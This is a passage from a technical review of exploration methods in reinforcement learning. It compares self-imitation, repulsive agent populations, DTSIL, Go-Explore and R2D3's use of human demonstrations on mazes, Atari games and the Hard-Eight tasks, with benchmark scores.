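But copying was not the only cause. Gangwani, Liu and Peng also trained independent PPO agents without self-imitation (ν = 0) in the same maze, and these behaved much like the imitating ones. The maze results show that self-imitation fails to free an agent from a nearby reward, but not how much it adds to the trap. The researchers state on their conference poster that self-imitation speeds up convergence to the smaller reward. That is plausible given the arithmetic above, but the maze results only map where the agents went after training,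 so they don't measure how quickly the agents converged.

The robot tasks gave a similar result. In SparseHopper, a one-legged robot earns a reward for forward speed only after it has travelled past a threshold distance. Until then it gets a bonus for staying upright and a small penalty for moving its joints. Gangwani, Liu and Peng found that every trajectory in the memory showed the robot standing, upright or tilted, and collecting the bonus. In the ordinary Hopper task, each small hop forward raises the return, so the memory can improve gradually. In SparseHopper, a short hop adds to the penalty and earns no extra reward, so standing still ranks higher than a clumsy first attempt at hopping. The robot trained with plain PPO also ended up standing still.

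They illustrate the problem of luck with two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability p and the other with a slightly higher probability. Suppose the probabilities are 50% and 60% and the agent tries both equally often. Because the memory stores only wins, about 45% of its trajectories will come from the worse action. The simplest algorithm in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) avoids this without a discriminator by rewarding each action with the average return of all past trajectories that include it, including failures. Guo, Oh and colleagues found that imitation still helped on Walker when they added noise to the robot's observations, but noisy observations are a different problem from lucky rewards.

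### Pushing a group of agents apart

As a remedy, Gangwani, Liu and Peng train eight agents together and push them toward different behaviour. They build on a method that Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, had introduced to train a set of varied policies at once. In each round, the update to agent i is the average, over all agents j in the group, of

k(i, j) × (the direction that improves agent j) + α × (the direction that makes agent i less like agent j)

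Here k(i, j) is a similarity score equal to e^(−d/T), where d is the difference between the two agents and T is a constant set to 0.5. The score is 1 for identical agents and shrinks as they diverge. The first term therefore lets similar agents learn from each other, while the second term, the repulsion, spreads the group out. The repulsion's weight α falls steadily during training, so the agents first separate and then concentrate on improving. Each agent still imitates its own best trajectories and has its own memory, so an agent pushed into a new part of the maze can fill its memory with what it finds there.

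Liu and colleagues measured d as the distance between the weights of the two neural networks. But networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the network's output. Agents may therefore move far apart by this measure and all still go to the red region. Gangwani, Liu and Peng instead measured d as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the two agents visit.

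This lets them turn repulsion into a reward as well. For each step, agent i receives log D, where D is now the probability that the step came from agent i rather than agent j. Agent i receives −2.3 for a step that agent j takes nine times as often, but only −0.1 for a step that agent i takes nine times as often. The formula is the imitation reward with its sign reversed and another agent in place of the memory.

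Eight independent agents that each choose route B 1% of the time still need an expected 100,000 episodes in total to reach a first success. If repulsion makes one of the eight always choose B, that agent needs an expected 1,000 episodes, or 8,000 across the whole group.

In the maze, the repelling agents covered much more of the floor, and several reached the green region. Gangwani, Liu and Peng show this on a map and do not report how often it happened over repeated runs.

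They ran further experiments on three robot tasks that reward speed only beyond a threshold distance. They compared four groups of eight agents, each group using the same number of simulated steps: independent PPO, independent self-imitation, and self-imitation with each of the two kinds of repulsion. Repulsion based on behaviour did best, and repulsion based on network weights did less well. This was the only test of the distance measure, with three runs per task. They also compared the best group with EX², which trains a single policy with an exploration bonus.

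| Task | EX² | Self-imitation with behaviour-based repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| SparseHalfCheetah | −286 | 769 |
| SparseHopper | 1,477 | 1,949 |
| SparseAnt | −3.9 | 208 |

From each group, they picked the best agent after training. This favours a varied group, because only one of its eight agents has to get lucky. It is a fair way to choose a policy for use, but it shows little about how many of the eight escaped.

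The experiments also leave out a group of PPO agents with repulsion but no self-imitation. The researchers conclude in their slides that diversity helps agents discover the sparse rewards and self-imitation then helps them exploit those rewards. The first claim has good support, since adding repulsion to self-imitating agents changed the outcome. The evidence for the second comes from the earlier tasks with late rewards. Repulsion alone might have solved the maze, where the green region gives a reward at every step.

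### The cost of training eight agents

A group needs more computation than a single agent, even with the same number of simulated steps. Comparing every pair of agents directly would require 28 discriminators for a group of eight. Gangwani, Liu and Peng instead use one network per agent, which estimates how often that agent visits each state and action. But each agent also needs nine value networks, one for the true reward, one for the imitation reward and one for the repulsion from each of the other seven agents, so the group needs 72. In each round, every agent sends its updates, its visit network and its latest trajectories to all the others.

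The group also has to share its experience. If the number of simulated steps is fixed, each of eight agents gets an eighth of them. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues point out in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that too large a group leaves each agent little time to explore, while too small a group loses the benefit of variety.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also criticize methods that measure variety by the average distance between pairs of agents. A group can score highly by splitting into two distant clusters of near-identical agents, and agents can keep swapping behaviours without any of them perfecting one. The first problem affects the repulsion of Gangwani, Liu and Peng less, because that repulsion weakens as two agents move apart. Parker-Holder and colleagues instead put all the similarity scores in a matrix and maximize its determinant,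 which is zero if any two agents are identical. Their algorithm also learns during training whether to reward variety at all.

One of their tests resembles the maze. A point has to reach a goal behind a wall, and its reward is higher the closer it is to the goal, so heading straight for the wall scores better at first than going around it. With five agents, their method found the way around in all ten runs, while a method without any reward for variety and one based on average distance both got stuck at the wall. On four standard robot tasks that need little exploration, the average-distance method failed to train, often after a good start, because it abandoned successful behaviour to pursue novelty. Their method lost very little performance on these tasks.

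Researchers still use repulsion. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues trained groups of eight PPO agents on Atari games. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, every independent agent patrolled near the sea floor. The repelling agents spread out over different depths, and in four of five runs the best of them stayed just below the surface and outscored every independent agent. On simulated robots, repulsion lowered the group's average score, but its best agents did nearly as well as the best independent ones. The researchers also found that the exact form of their objective sometimes rewarded an agent for getting worse at the task in order to be different. This made training unstable, so they fixed the weight of the task reward at 1.

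Hedayatian and colleagues have to choose in advance which features of behaviour should differ, such as the submarine's depth. When they applied the method to language models solving mathematics problems, with features such as the use of Python code or LaTeX, the models came to differ mostly in how they presented solutions and much less in how they solved them. An agent stuck at a small reward needs to go to different places from the others. Comparing the states that agents visit captures this difference in a maze, but requires estimating those visits for every agent.

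## Apple-Gold and Montezuma's Revenge, where varied episodes beat the best ones

Gangwani, Liu and Peng trained eight agents to behave differently from one another. Guo and colleagues instead stored varied experience in a single agent's memory, which keeps the best route to every place the agent has visited, including places where it earned nothing or lost points.

### Two apples or one piece of gold

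Their simplest test is Apple-Gold, a maze on a 17-by-13 grid. The agent starts in the lower left and has 45 steps, and in each step it moves one square or stays put. Two apples worth 1 each lie close by. A piece of gold worth 10 lies much farther away, across rocky ground where each step reduces the reward by 0.05.

In Apple-Gold, an agent that takes both apples earns 2. The best return is 8.5, the value of the gold minus the penalty for 30 steps over rock. An agent that took even one apple would need 50 steps over rock to end with 8.5, and an episode doesn't allow that many, so the best route skips both apples. In the two-apple grid world of Oh and colleagues, by contrast, the best policy collected everything.

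Early in training the agent moves almost at random. It typically gets about six squares from its start in 45 moves, so it often finds apples and almost never finds gold. Because crossing rock is penalized, an episode that covers 20 rocky squares and then runs out of time returns −1, while standing still returns 0 and collecting the apples returns 2. A memory that ranks episodes by return therefore drops every partial trip toward the gold, however close it came. When Guo and colleagues added the self-imitation loss of Oh and colleagues to PPO, the buffer soon filled with trajectories around the apples, and the agent's average return stayed at 2.

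### Reaching the gold without learning the way

Guo and colleagues gave PPO a count-based exploration bonus of 10/√N, which should draw the agent to the many unvisited squares on the far side of the rock. This agent occasionally reached the gold, with a best episode of about 8.5, but its average return was only about 4. In the 2019 preprint, where the agent always started from the same square, it went back to collecting apples.

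This bonus is worth as much as the gold on a first visit, but only 0.1 after 10,000 visits. PPO trains only on fresh episodes, so it has to learn from a few lucky trips that the route ends in gold before the bonus fades. Otherwise, only the 30 small penalties remain along the route, and the agent settles for the apples again. Guo and colleagues blame both the penalties and the network's tendency to forget rare successes.

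They checked this with a variant of their own method that pursues the same sum of reward and bonus, but stores the episodes with the highest sums and imitates them. This variant and PPO with the bonus each found the gold in three of five runs. The variant kept collecting it in all three, while PPO ended up at the apples. Since the two agents found the gold equally often, the difference must come from what happened afterward. PPO soon threw the good episode away, which is an extreme weighting failure because the episode then had no weight at all.

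Each agent also had two runs in which it never found the gold. Ranking episodes by reward plus bonus did not prevent these discovery failures. The full method, which also returns to rarely visited places, averaged close to 8.5. Five runs is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect from the two kinds of failure.

### The DTSIL algorithm

Guo and colleagues call the full method Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL). Each entry in its memory holds a state, the best trajectory to that state so far, and the number n of visits to the state. Very similar states share an entry. The agent starts with an empty memory and repeats four steps.

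1. It picks an entry as its destination. In exploration mode, the probability of an entry is proportional to 1/√n. In imitation mode, the agent picks from the entries with the highest total reward.
2. It follows the stored trajectory to that state, without having to match it exactly.
3. Once it gets to the end, it takes random actions until the episode is over.
4. It goes through every state of the new episode. A state that is not in the memory gets an entry. For a state that is, the new route replaces the stored one if it earned more, or if it earned the same in fewer steps.

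The probability of imitation mode rises steadily from 0 to 1 over training, so the agent explores widely at first and later perfects its best trajectories.

The 1/√n rule steers the agent toward rarely visited states. Suppose the memory holds 50 states around the apples, each with 10,000 visits, and ten states out on the rock, each with four. Each apple state has a weight of 0.01 and each rock state a weight of 0.5, for totals of 0.5 for the apples and 5 for the rock. The agent therefore heads for the rock in about 91% of its exploratory episodes, although the rock accounts for less than 0.01% of its past visits. Because it begins its random moves at the edge of the known area, six more squares are enough to extend the map.

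A trajectory in this memory can replace only one that ends in the same state, so the definition of a state affects which trajectories the memory keeps. In Apple-Gold, the state is the agent's position together with its total positive reward so far. An agent that reaches a rocky square with two apples has a higher return than one that went there directly, but it has used more of its 45 steps. If position alone defined the state, the apple route would replace the direct one. With the reward included, both stay in memory.

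The agent has to learn to follow a trajectory. The network receives the stored states ten at a time, along with the agent's own recent states, and predicts the next action. If the agent reaches any of the next few states on the trajectory (the next two in Apple-Gold, the next eight in Atari games), it receives the environment's reward plus 0.1. Otherwise it receives nothing, not even the environment's reward. Because any of the next few states counts, the agent can skip states, take shortcuts and recover from mistakes, and it may come across new places on the way.

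Under this rule, each rocky step along the stored route gives a reward of 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so 30 of them add up to +1.5 instead of −1.5. Leaving the route for the apples gives 0. PPO trains the policy on these rewards, and an added imitation loss makes the stored actions more likely.

Because the policy takes the trajectory as an input, the stored routes also interfere with each other less. In the two-route example, copying route A made route B less likely. A DTSIL agent instead learns to take whichever route it is given. The two skills share a network, so practice on one can still affect the other, but 10,000 trips to the apples do not directly reduce the chance of crossing the rock.

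In the 2019 runs, the agent found the best route after about five million steps and later learned to follow it almost perfectly. To test whether it needed a learned policy, Guo and colleagues also ran a simpler agent that kept the same varied memory but replayed the stored actions blindly before exploring. This agent did poorly once the starting square varied. They also reimplemented the eight-agent method of Gangwani, Liu and Peng. Its agents spread over different parts of the maze and explored more than plain self-imitation, but no single agent explored well enough to find the best route.

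In a harder test of discovery, the agent moves down a grid of 30 rows and has to go right at all 30 steps to earn a reward of 1. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, and random moves succeed about once in a billion episodes. PPO failed with and without self-imitation, and PPO with the bonus did not always succeed within 12 million steps. DTSIL learned the route. On a grid of ten rows, where random moves succeed about once in 1,000 episodes, every method learned the route.

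### Keys for the wrong doors

Montezuma's Revenge has a less obvious trap. The first level has 24 rooms and four keys, and each key opens one door. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player has to collect at least three keys to finish the level, save two of them until the third-to-last room, and visit at least 15 rooms on the way. An agent holding two keys can easily reach doors in the middle of the map, and opening them gives a small immediate reward. But it will then probably have no keys left for the two doors on the bottom floor, which it must open to clear the level.

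In Montezuma's Revenge, self-imitation teaches an agent to open its first door, but then makes it use later keys as soon as it can. Going for the apples in Apple-Gold also uses up time, but a used key is gone for good.

Guo and colleagues describe a state in Montezuma's Revenge by the room, the agent's position in it and the total positive reward so far. Opening a door raises that total, so the buffer has separate entries for an agent standing in a corridor with both keys and one standing there after spending a key. It therefore keeps the trajectory with the unspent keys even though its return is lower.

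In Montezuma's Revenge, PPO with an exploration bonus often opened a nearby door. Guo and colleagues added the same kind of bonus to DTSIL, which scored worse than PPO early in training because it was learning to follow all kinds of trajectories. Later it found ways through the first level and passed 20,000 points. In the 2019 runs, DTSIL discovered about 40 rooms on average, while PPO with the bonus never got beyond the first level.

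Two simulated mazes reproduce the problem of where to use a key, without the skulls and ropes. The agent is a moving point that earns 1 for a key, 2 for opening a door and 6 for the treasure, and each key works once. In one maze, a blue key near the start opens a blue door in the upper part, for a return of 3. The same key can instead open a blue door at the bottom, which leads to the treasure and a return of 9. In the other maze, the agent has to carry the blue key past the upper door, pick up a green key and open two doors at the bottom, for a return of 12. PPO, PPO with the bonus and PPO with self-imitation could all get stuck at a lower return in these mazes, while DTSIL reached high returns in both. Guo and colleagues ran each method three times.

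The paper also includes a simplified Montezuma's Revenge, with the 24 rooms as plain grids and a treasure worth 10,000. PPO with the bonus sometimes reached the treasure with a total of 11,200, close to the maximum of 11,600, but as in Apple-Gold, it did not learn to repeat this. DTSIL learned to collect everything and reach the maximum.

### What the Montezuma scores rest on

In the 2019 preprint, DTSIL averaged 20,187 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,500 for Oh and colleagues' self-imitating agent. The best method in the comparison that used only the screen image scored 11,618. In the version published at NeurIPS 2020, Guo and colleagues report 22,616 for DTSIL, even though sticky actions made the test harder. The table lists the main scores from the published version.

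| Method | Frames of play (billions) | Information besides the screen | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTSIL with exploration bonus | 3.2 | Position, from game memory | 22,616 |
| Never Give Up, with hand-made state description | 35 | Position, inventory and similar details | 15,000 |
| PPO with exploration bonus | 3.2 | Position, from game memory | 12,338 |
| PPO with contingency-aware exploration | 2 | None | 11,618 |
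| Abstract-HRL | 2 | Position, inventory and similar details | 11,000 |
| Never Give Up | 35 | None | 10,400 |
| Random network distillation | 16 | None | 10,070 |
| Agent57 | 100 | None | 9,352 |
| Self-imitation learning | 0.2 | None | 2,500 |

DTSIL read the agent's room and position directly from the game's memory, so it could recognize when two screens showed the same place. A method that receives only pixels has to infer this. DTSIL also played 16 times as many frames as the self-imitating agent, so the ninefold difference between their scores doesn't measure the value of varied memory. Other methods in the table scored less than DTSIL despite having at least as much information or playing far longer.

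PPO with the exploration bonus is the fairest comparison, since it had the same position data, kind of bonus and number of frames. DTSIL scored 1.8 times as much. That is good evidence for the method, though it comes from three runs that differed a lot. Guo and colleagues explain that a few states in the game carry huge rewards, which a run can exploit if it happens to find one.

The gap between these two agents was much smaller in Venture, where rewards are relatively easy to find (2,011 compared with 1,817). In Pitfall, a jungle game in which most actions cost a few points, PPO with the bonus scored 0 and DTSIL scored 12,446. As with the rock in Apple-Gold, an agent has to keep trajectories with negative returns before it can find a positive one. DTSIL's advantage is thus largest where good routes look bad at first, as one would expect from its design.

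The state description also had a large effect. When Guo and colleagues replaced total reward in that description with the level and the number of keys, DTSIL's score in the 2019 experiments rose to about 29,817, because the memory spread similar situations over fewer entries.

### Go-Explore, which returns before it explores

DTSIL extends *Go-Explore* (2019), which also stores places and the best trajectory to each. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues describe a fuller version of Go-Explore and name two reasons why agents fail to explore.

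One problem is detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising area. Suppose a bonus draws the agent into two corridors in turn. After it finishes with one, it may have forgotten how to get back to the far end of the other, and it has already used up the bonus that led it there. The bonus agent in Apple-Gold had a similar problem with the gold. The other is derailment, in which the agent's own random actions keep it from getting back. If 5% of its actions are random, it has a 21% chance of completing a 30-step route with no random action, and a 0.6% chance of completing a 100-step one. Lowering that 5% would help it return, but it would explore little once it arrived.

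Go-Explore separates returning to a state from exploring onward. It groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive of them, along with the highest-scoring trajectory to each. It picks a cell, favoring those it has explored least, and returns there without any exploration. Then it takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that it moves in a consistent direction. In the basic version, the program saves the state of the game at each cell and reloads it, so the agent doesn't have to walk back.

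The resulting action sequences work only if nothing random happens, so Go-Explore has a second phase that trains a policy from ten trajectories, each found in a separate run. The agent starts near the end of a trajectory and practises until it scores at least as well as the trajectory did, then starts a little earlier, repeating this until it reaches the beginning. It trains with sticky actions and can end up scoring higher than the trajectories it learned from. On Montezuma's Revenge, the search found trajectories averaging 24,758 points, and the trained policies averaged 43,791, compared with 4,753 for an average human. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the gain to finer optimization in the second phase and to the agent's freedom to follow the best of its ten trajectories. On Gravitar, however, the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

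This version used no position data and defined cells by shrinking the game's image until similar screens looked the same. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by level, room, position and keys instead, the trained policies averaged 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million. They reached 102,571 on Pitfall, where the maximum is 112,000. Knowing which features matter therefore raised the Montezuma's Revenge score about 40-fold, far more than the difference between most algorithms in the table above.

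Some of that knowledge deals with the key trap directly. For each position, the search adds 1 to the selection weight of the cell in which the agent holds the most keys. A cell with 99 exploratory visits normally has a weight of 0.1 if the archive already holds its neighbours, so the addition makes the search 11 times as likely to continue from there. The designers knew that unspent keys were valuable and built this into the search, whereas DTSIL only keeps such trajectories available and treats them like any other.

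Reloading a saved game is a large advantage that a robot in a real kitchen would not have, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that has to play its way back. Its policy follows the stored route cell by cell, much as DTSIL does. This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. It also uses self-imitation, with one of every 16 parallel players replaying stored trajectories. The agent's actions become more random only while it is taking too long to reach the next cell. After arriving, it can explore by giving its policy new goals, which found about four times as many new cells as random actions did.

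The two groups compared their methods, and each found its own better. Guo and colleagues ran Go-Explore without reloading, counted the steps it would need to walk back, and found that DTSIL discovered more distinct states for the same amount of play. However, they used a simpler selection rule than Go-Explore's own. Ecoffet and colleagues found their version of Go-Explore ahead by roughly 18,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 on Pitfall after 3.2 billion frames, but they used DTSIL's 2019 scores. DTSIL later reached 12,446 on Pitfall, which would bring the lead there close to zero.

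Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that earns a reward only for placing an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus and the same definition of cells as Go-Explore found no reward in two billion frames. Go-Explore found successful trajectories for every shelf within 20 million frames, and 99% of the policies it trained from them worked reliably. In 18 of 20 runs, the bonus agent touched the object at least ten times as often as it grasped it. It had discovered grasping but could not reliably return to it, which is good evidence that derailment is an obstacle.

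An archive that keeps the best trajectory to each cell can still store one that succeeded by luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a bridge some distance away. By saving its progress after each lucky dodge, the search can find a way straight through the traffic. That route is shorter, so it replaces the route over the bridge, even though there may be no policy that can repeat it safely. The researchers suggest recording how often the agent succeeds in returning to a cell, and replacing a route only when the new one is reliable. They did not need this for the Atari games and did not test it.

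### Later agents on the same games

Agent57, which appeared at about the same time as the fuller Go-Explore, was the other system to beat average human scores on the whole Atari benchmark. It trains a family of policies that range from very exploratory to purely greedy and learns which to use, without keeping an archive. On Pitfall it scored 18,756, more than DTSIL, but it needed 100 billion frames and its evaluation did not include sticky actions. Go-Explore outscored it on seven of the 11 games that Ecoffet and colleagues tested in full, using 30 to 40 billion frames per game.

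Montezuma's Revenge remains difficult for agents that have to learn quickly from the screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods based on intrinsic rewards, such as exploration bonuses, still fail to score. Its method, which rewards the agent for improving its predictions, earned its first points within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. A reimplementation of Never Give Up had scored nothing after 50 million steps. These runs are much shorter than those in the table, which use billions of frames, so they show how quickly an agent starts scoring but not how well it could eventually play.

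Methods that keep an archive still rely on hand-made descriptions of the game. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses Go-Explore as its baseline, and both run with the original cells and selection weights, including the extra weight for keys.

A good state description does not protect an agent from every distractor in the game. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously undocumented bug in a room with a rolling skull. If the agent jumps from a rope onto the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and pays a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can repeat this loop forever without leaving the level. A memory that ranks trajectories by score would favour these loops over any attempt to go further. DTSIL's original state description might make things worse because it includes the total reward, so every loop would look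 like an unvisited place. The 2026 method searches with many copies of the game at once, detects the bug from the agent's position, and replaces the affected copy with a duplicate of a better one.

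## How large a share of training human demonstrations should have in the Hard-Eight tasks

Go-Explore and DTSIL find their stored trajectories by searching. When people supply the trajectories instead, a designer has to decide what share of the agent's training data they should make up. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) varied this share for the R2D3 agent on the Hard-Eight tasks. On every task where the share made a difference, the agent did best when only about one training item in 256 came from a person. Without any demonstrations, it never earned a positive reward.

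### Two buffers and a demo ratio

R2D3 is a deep Q-learning agent. Its network estimates the return from each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, 256 copies of the agent play at once, with rates of random action ranging from under 0.1% to 40%. Their experience goes into one replay buffer, and a second buffer holds 100 human demonstrations of the task.

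Each training batch has 32 items, each a stretch of 80 consecutive steps. The program draws each item from the demonstrations with probability ρ, the demo ratio, and otherwise from the agent's own experience. Because it chooses separately for each item, demonstrations can average less than one item per batch. At ρ = 1/256, a demonstration item appears on average once every eight batches. At the ratio of 1/4 used in Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, there would be an average of eight per batch, 64 times as many.

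R2D3 learns from a demonstration exactly as it learns from its own play, with no imitation loss. It moves its estimate for an action toward the sum of the next five rewards and the estimated return after them. When a demonstration ends in a reward, the estimates rise first for the last few steps, then for progressively earlier ones.

The network also has a memory that keeps information from earlier observations, which the agent needs because it sees only what is in front of it.

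### The eight tasks

In each task, the agent chooses among 46 actions to move through a simulated 3D space and must reach a large apple, which ends the episode. A human demonstration lasts several hundred frames. The table gives the average reward of the demonstrations and the result for R2D3.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Human average | R2D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Knock an object off a high plinth with a stick, then touch it to a sensor | 7.8 | Above human average |
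| Drawbridge | Choose a path across platforms, using up a key at each bridge | 12.3 | Above human average |
| Navigate Cubes | Dig through a wall of blocks and find a ramp | 7.9 | Above human average |
| Push Blocks | Push a block of the right colour into a recess | 9.1 | Learned, below human average |
| Remember Sensor | Fetch a block that matches the colour of a distant sensor | 7.7 | Failed |
| Throw Across | Throw one key over a gap and carry another around it | 5.4 | Failed |
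| Wall Sensor | Touch a key to a sensor | 9.1 | Above human average |
| Wall Sensor Stack | Stack two blocks so that one stays against a sensor | 8.6 | Learned in one of five runs |

The starting position, colours and object positions change from episode to episode, so replaying a demonstrator's exact actions or Go-Explore's recorded action sequences will almost never work.

Drawbridge is the task most like the examples in earlier sections. The agent starts at one end of a network of platforms. Each platform has one key and several drawbridges, and opening a bridge destroys the key, so the agent can't try one bridge and then another. Some paths have small apples that add to the reward, and their positions change in every episode. A person can therefore reach the large apple by a mediocre path, and the recording will look like a success. Copying that person's turns would also be useless in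 the next episode, when the small apples lie elsewhere, so the agent has to learn to choose a path by looking at the layout.

In the other seven tasks, the only positive reward is the large apple, so they contain no distractor, like the Animal-AI arenas.

### What imitation, memory and practice each add

R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks. Gulcehre and colleagues compared it with three simpler agents, each missing one of its parts.

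The first baseline was behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action and doesn't learn from its own attempts. It used the same network and 100 demonstrations as R2D3, but failed on all eight tasks even after a search over learning rates. The second was R2D3 with a demo ratio of zero, which is an earlier agent called R2D2. It earned no positive reward in at least 10 billion steps per task. The third used demonstrations but had no memory, and it also failed even though the researchers tuned its demo ratio separately. This agent and behaviour cloning occasionally earned a reward in Drawbridge and Navigate Cubes.

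The demonstrations therefore helped only an agent that could also practise and remember. Gulcehre and colleagues suspected that R2D3 failed on Remember Sensor and Throw Across because those tasks demand the most memory. For Throw Across, a follow-up experiment points to the demonstrations instead. Only 54% of the original ones had succeeded, and after the researchers collected 30 more, the same agent solved the task in every run. The agent solved Remember Sensor only occasionally, even with changes that shortened the episodes and gave the network more of its earlier context.

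### Why a small share worked best

To test the demo ratio, the researchers trained 120 agents, five for each combination of four ratios and the six tasks R2D3 could learn. They counted an agent as successful if it reached the large apple in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes. Agents trained with lower ratios consistently succeeded more often. A ratio of 1/256 was best on Baseball, Navigate Cubes, Push Blocks and Wall Sensor Stack, while all four ratios worked about equally well on Drawbridge and Wall Sensor.

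Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a larger share may make the agent overfit to the demonstrations and generalize poorly. This is plausible because 100 demonstrations show only 100 layouts. A network that trains on them constantly can learn to recognize those rooms and recall what happened next, which doesn't help in a new room. The agent's own play, by contrast, has a new layout in every episode.

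The results also fit a second explanation. Demonstrations mostly show actions that work, and the network's value estimates for other actions will sometimes be too high. The agent corrects these estimates by trying those actions and failing, and a larger demonstration share leaves less training for these corrections. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers also left open how the best ratio would change with more demonstrations.

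Drawbridge is the only one of these tasks in which a demonstration can succeed by a mediocre path, and the demonstration ratio made little difference there. An agent that always took a poor path to the large apple would still count as successful, but the learning curves were also similar at all four ratios, and R2D3 ended up above the human average. The weaker demonstrations don't seem to have held the agent back, at least at the ratios tested. But the demonstrators were good at this task, so their demonstrations contained little mediocre behaviour for the agent to copy.

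They were fairly good at most of the others too. An average reward of 5.4 and a success rate of 54% on Throw Across imply that the large apple is worth 10, so between 78% and 91% of the demonstrations succeeded on each of the five other tasks where it is the only reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how heavily to weight competent demonstrations, but little evidence about bad ones. Throw Across comes closest to testing bad ones, but adding 30 demonstrations raised both the number of successes and their share, so it isn't clear which of the two helped.

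DeepMind's public version of R2D3, in *Acme* (2020), has a similar limit. For one small exploration task with random outcomes, 20% of the demonstrations were failures. These failures came from the optimal policy and were due to chance, so they still showed good decisions.

### How demonstrations guide exploration without fixing the policy

Demonstrations changed what the agent tried long before it could solve a task. In Baseball, after 500 million steps, none of the agents earned any reward in 200 test episodes, but those with demonstrations were picking up the stick and raising it. The agents without demonstrations rarely touched the stick, and even less as training went on. By 4 billion steps, three of the five R2D3 agents were earning the reward in almost every episode. The other two were stuck on hitting the object off the plinth.

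In Push Blocks, reward-driven learning began only after about 20 billion steps. After 5 billion, the agent without demonstrations was still wandering randomly around the room, while R2D3 spent most of its time in the relevant areas and moved the blocks far more. By 12 billion steps, R2D3 was often pushing a block into the recess but hadn't yet learned that the colours must match. Pushing in the wrong block makes the task impossible to finish, so the agent was still failing even though it had copied the outline of the solution.

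R2D3 has no imitation loss, so it can depart from that outline once it finds something better. A demonstration raises the estimated value of a route, and the agent then follows that route often, with some random variation. If a variation leads to more reward, or to the same reward sooner, its estimated value rises above the original route's. The discount factor of 0.997 per step favors faster routes, since a reward 300 steps away is worth about 41% of its full value and one 150 steps away about 64%. In Baseball, R2D3 became more efficient than the demonstrators, who had found it awkward to rotate the stick with a keyboard and mouse.

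R2D3 departed most clearly from the demonstrations in Wall Sensor Stack. The demonstrators all stacked two blocks so that one kept touching the sensor, which held the door open. R2D3 instead found a bug that no demonstrator had used. If the agent pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, the sensor stayed active after contact ended, and the agent could walk through the door. When the researchers fixed the bug, R2D3 learned to stack the blocks.

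This shows that the agent can abandon the demonstrated solution, but the evidence is weak, because only one of the five runs learned the task quickly and the other four did not improve. Exploiting the bug was also similar to what the demonstrators did. An agent that imitates them early on will already be at the sensor holding a block, and only has to vary how it presses to find the bug. Finding a solution in a different part of the room would be a harder test.

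Agents with exploration bonuses can now solve many of these tasks without demonstrations. In *BYOL-Explore*, Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching situations that its model of the world predicted badly. A single agent trained on all eight tasks did well on five of them. It scored 11.38 on Drawbridge, just below the human average, while the same learning algorithm without a bonus scored 0. It beat the human average on Throw Across, but scored 0 on Remember Sensor and only 1.86 on Push Blocks.

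In *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) instead used a bonus based on visit counts for groups of similar situations. Their agent beat the human average on six of the eight tasks, including Push Blocks. The Hard-Eight tasks are therefore no longer evidence that an agent needs demonstrations to solve problems of this kind, although demonstrations are still an easy way to start when people can provide them.

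### Larger shares in later robot experiments

Researchers who train robots often use far larger shares. *RISE* (2026) improves a pre-trained robot policy with experience from a learned simulator. When original data made up a tenth of training, the success rate fell to 5%, which the paper attributes to the policy forgetting what it knew. A share of nine tenths also hurt. In *Never Too Late for Force* (2026), a robot learning to fold towels did much worse without earlier data than with a share of a half or a third, and improved fastest at a half.

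These policies could already do part of the task before reinforcement learning began, so the old data protected an existing skill, while R2D3 started with no skill to forget. The towel robot also had much less of its own data to learn from, collecting 20 to 30 episodes per experiment compared with billions of steps for R2D3.

Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov (2026), in *Rainbow-DemoRL*, found that filling half of each batch with demonstrations was the fastest of the single strategies they compared for simulated robot arms. Their conditions were much easier than Hard-Eight's because they had 5,000 to 10,000 trajectories per task, kept only those with at least 90% of the expert's best return, and gave the agent dense rewards.

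In *Fill in the Blanks*, Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025) found that training batches made up half of demonstrations helped little on two simulated control tasks with sparse rewards and ten demonstrations. They argue that most steps in a demonstration carry no reward, so mixing them in gives the network little to learn from. Their method assigns each demonstrated state a value based on its distance from success. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a state 100 steps before the goal gets a value of about 0.37. The method worked with as few as one demonstration. They tested no other share, so the result doesn't show whether a smaller share would have done better.

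Keeping the two kinds of data in separate buffers also seems to help. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) found that drawing equally from old and new data worked better than drawing at random from a shared buffer when retraining a goalkeeper agent on a situation it had handled badly.

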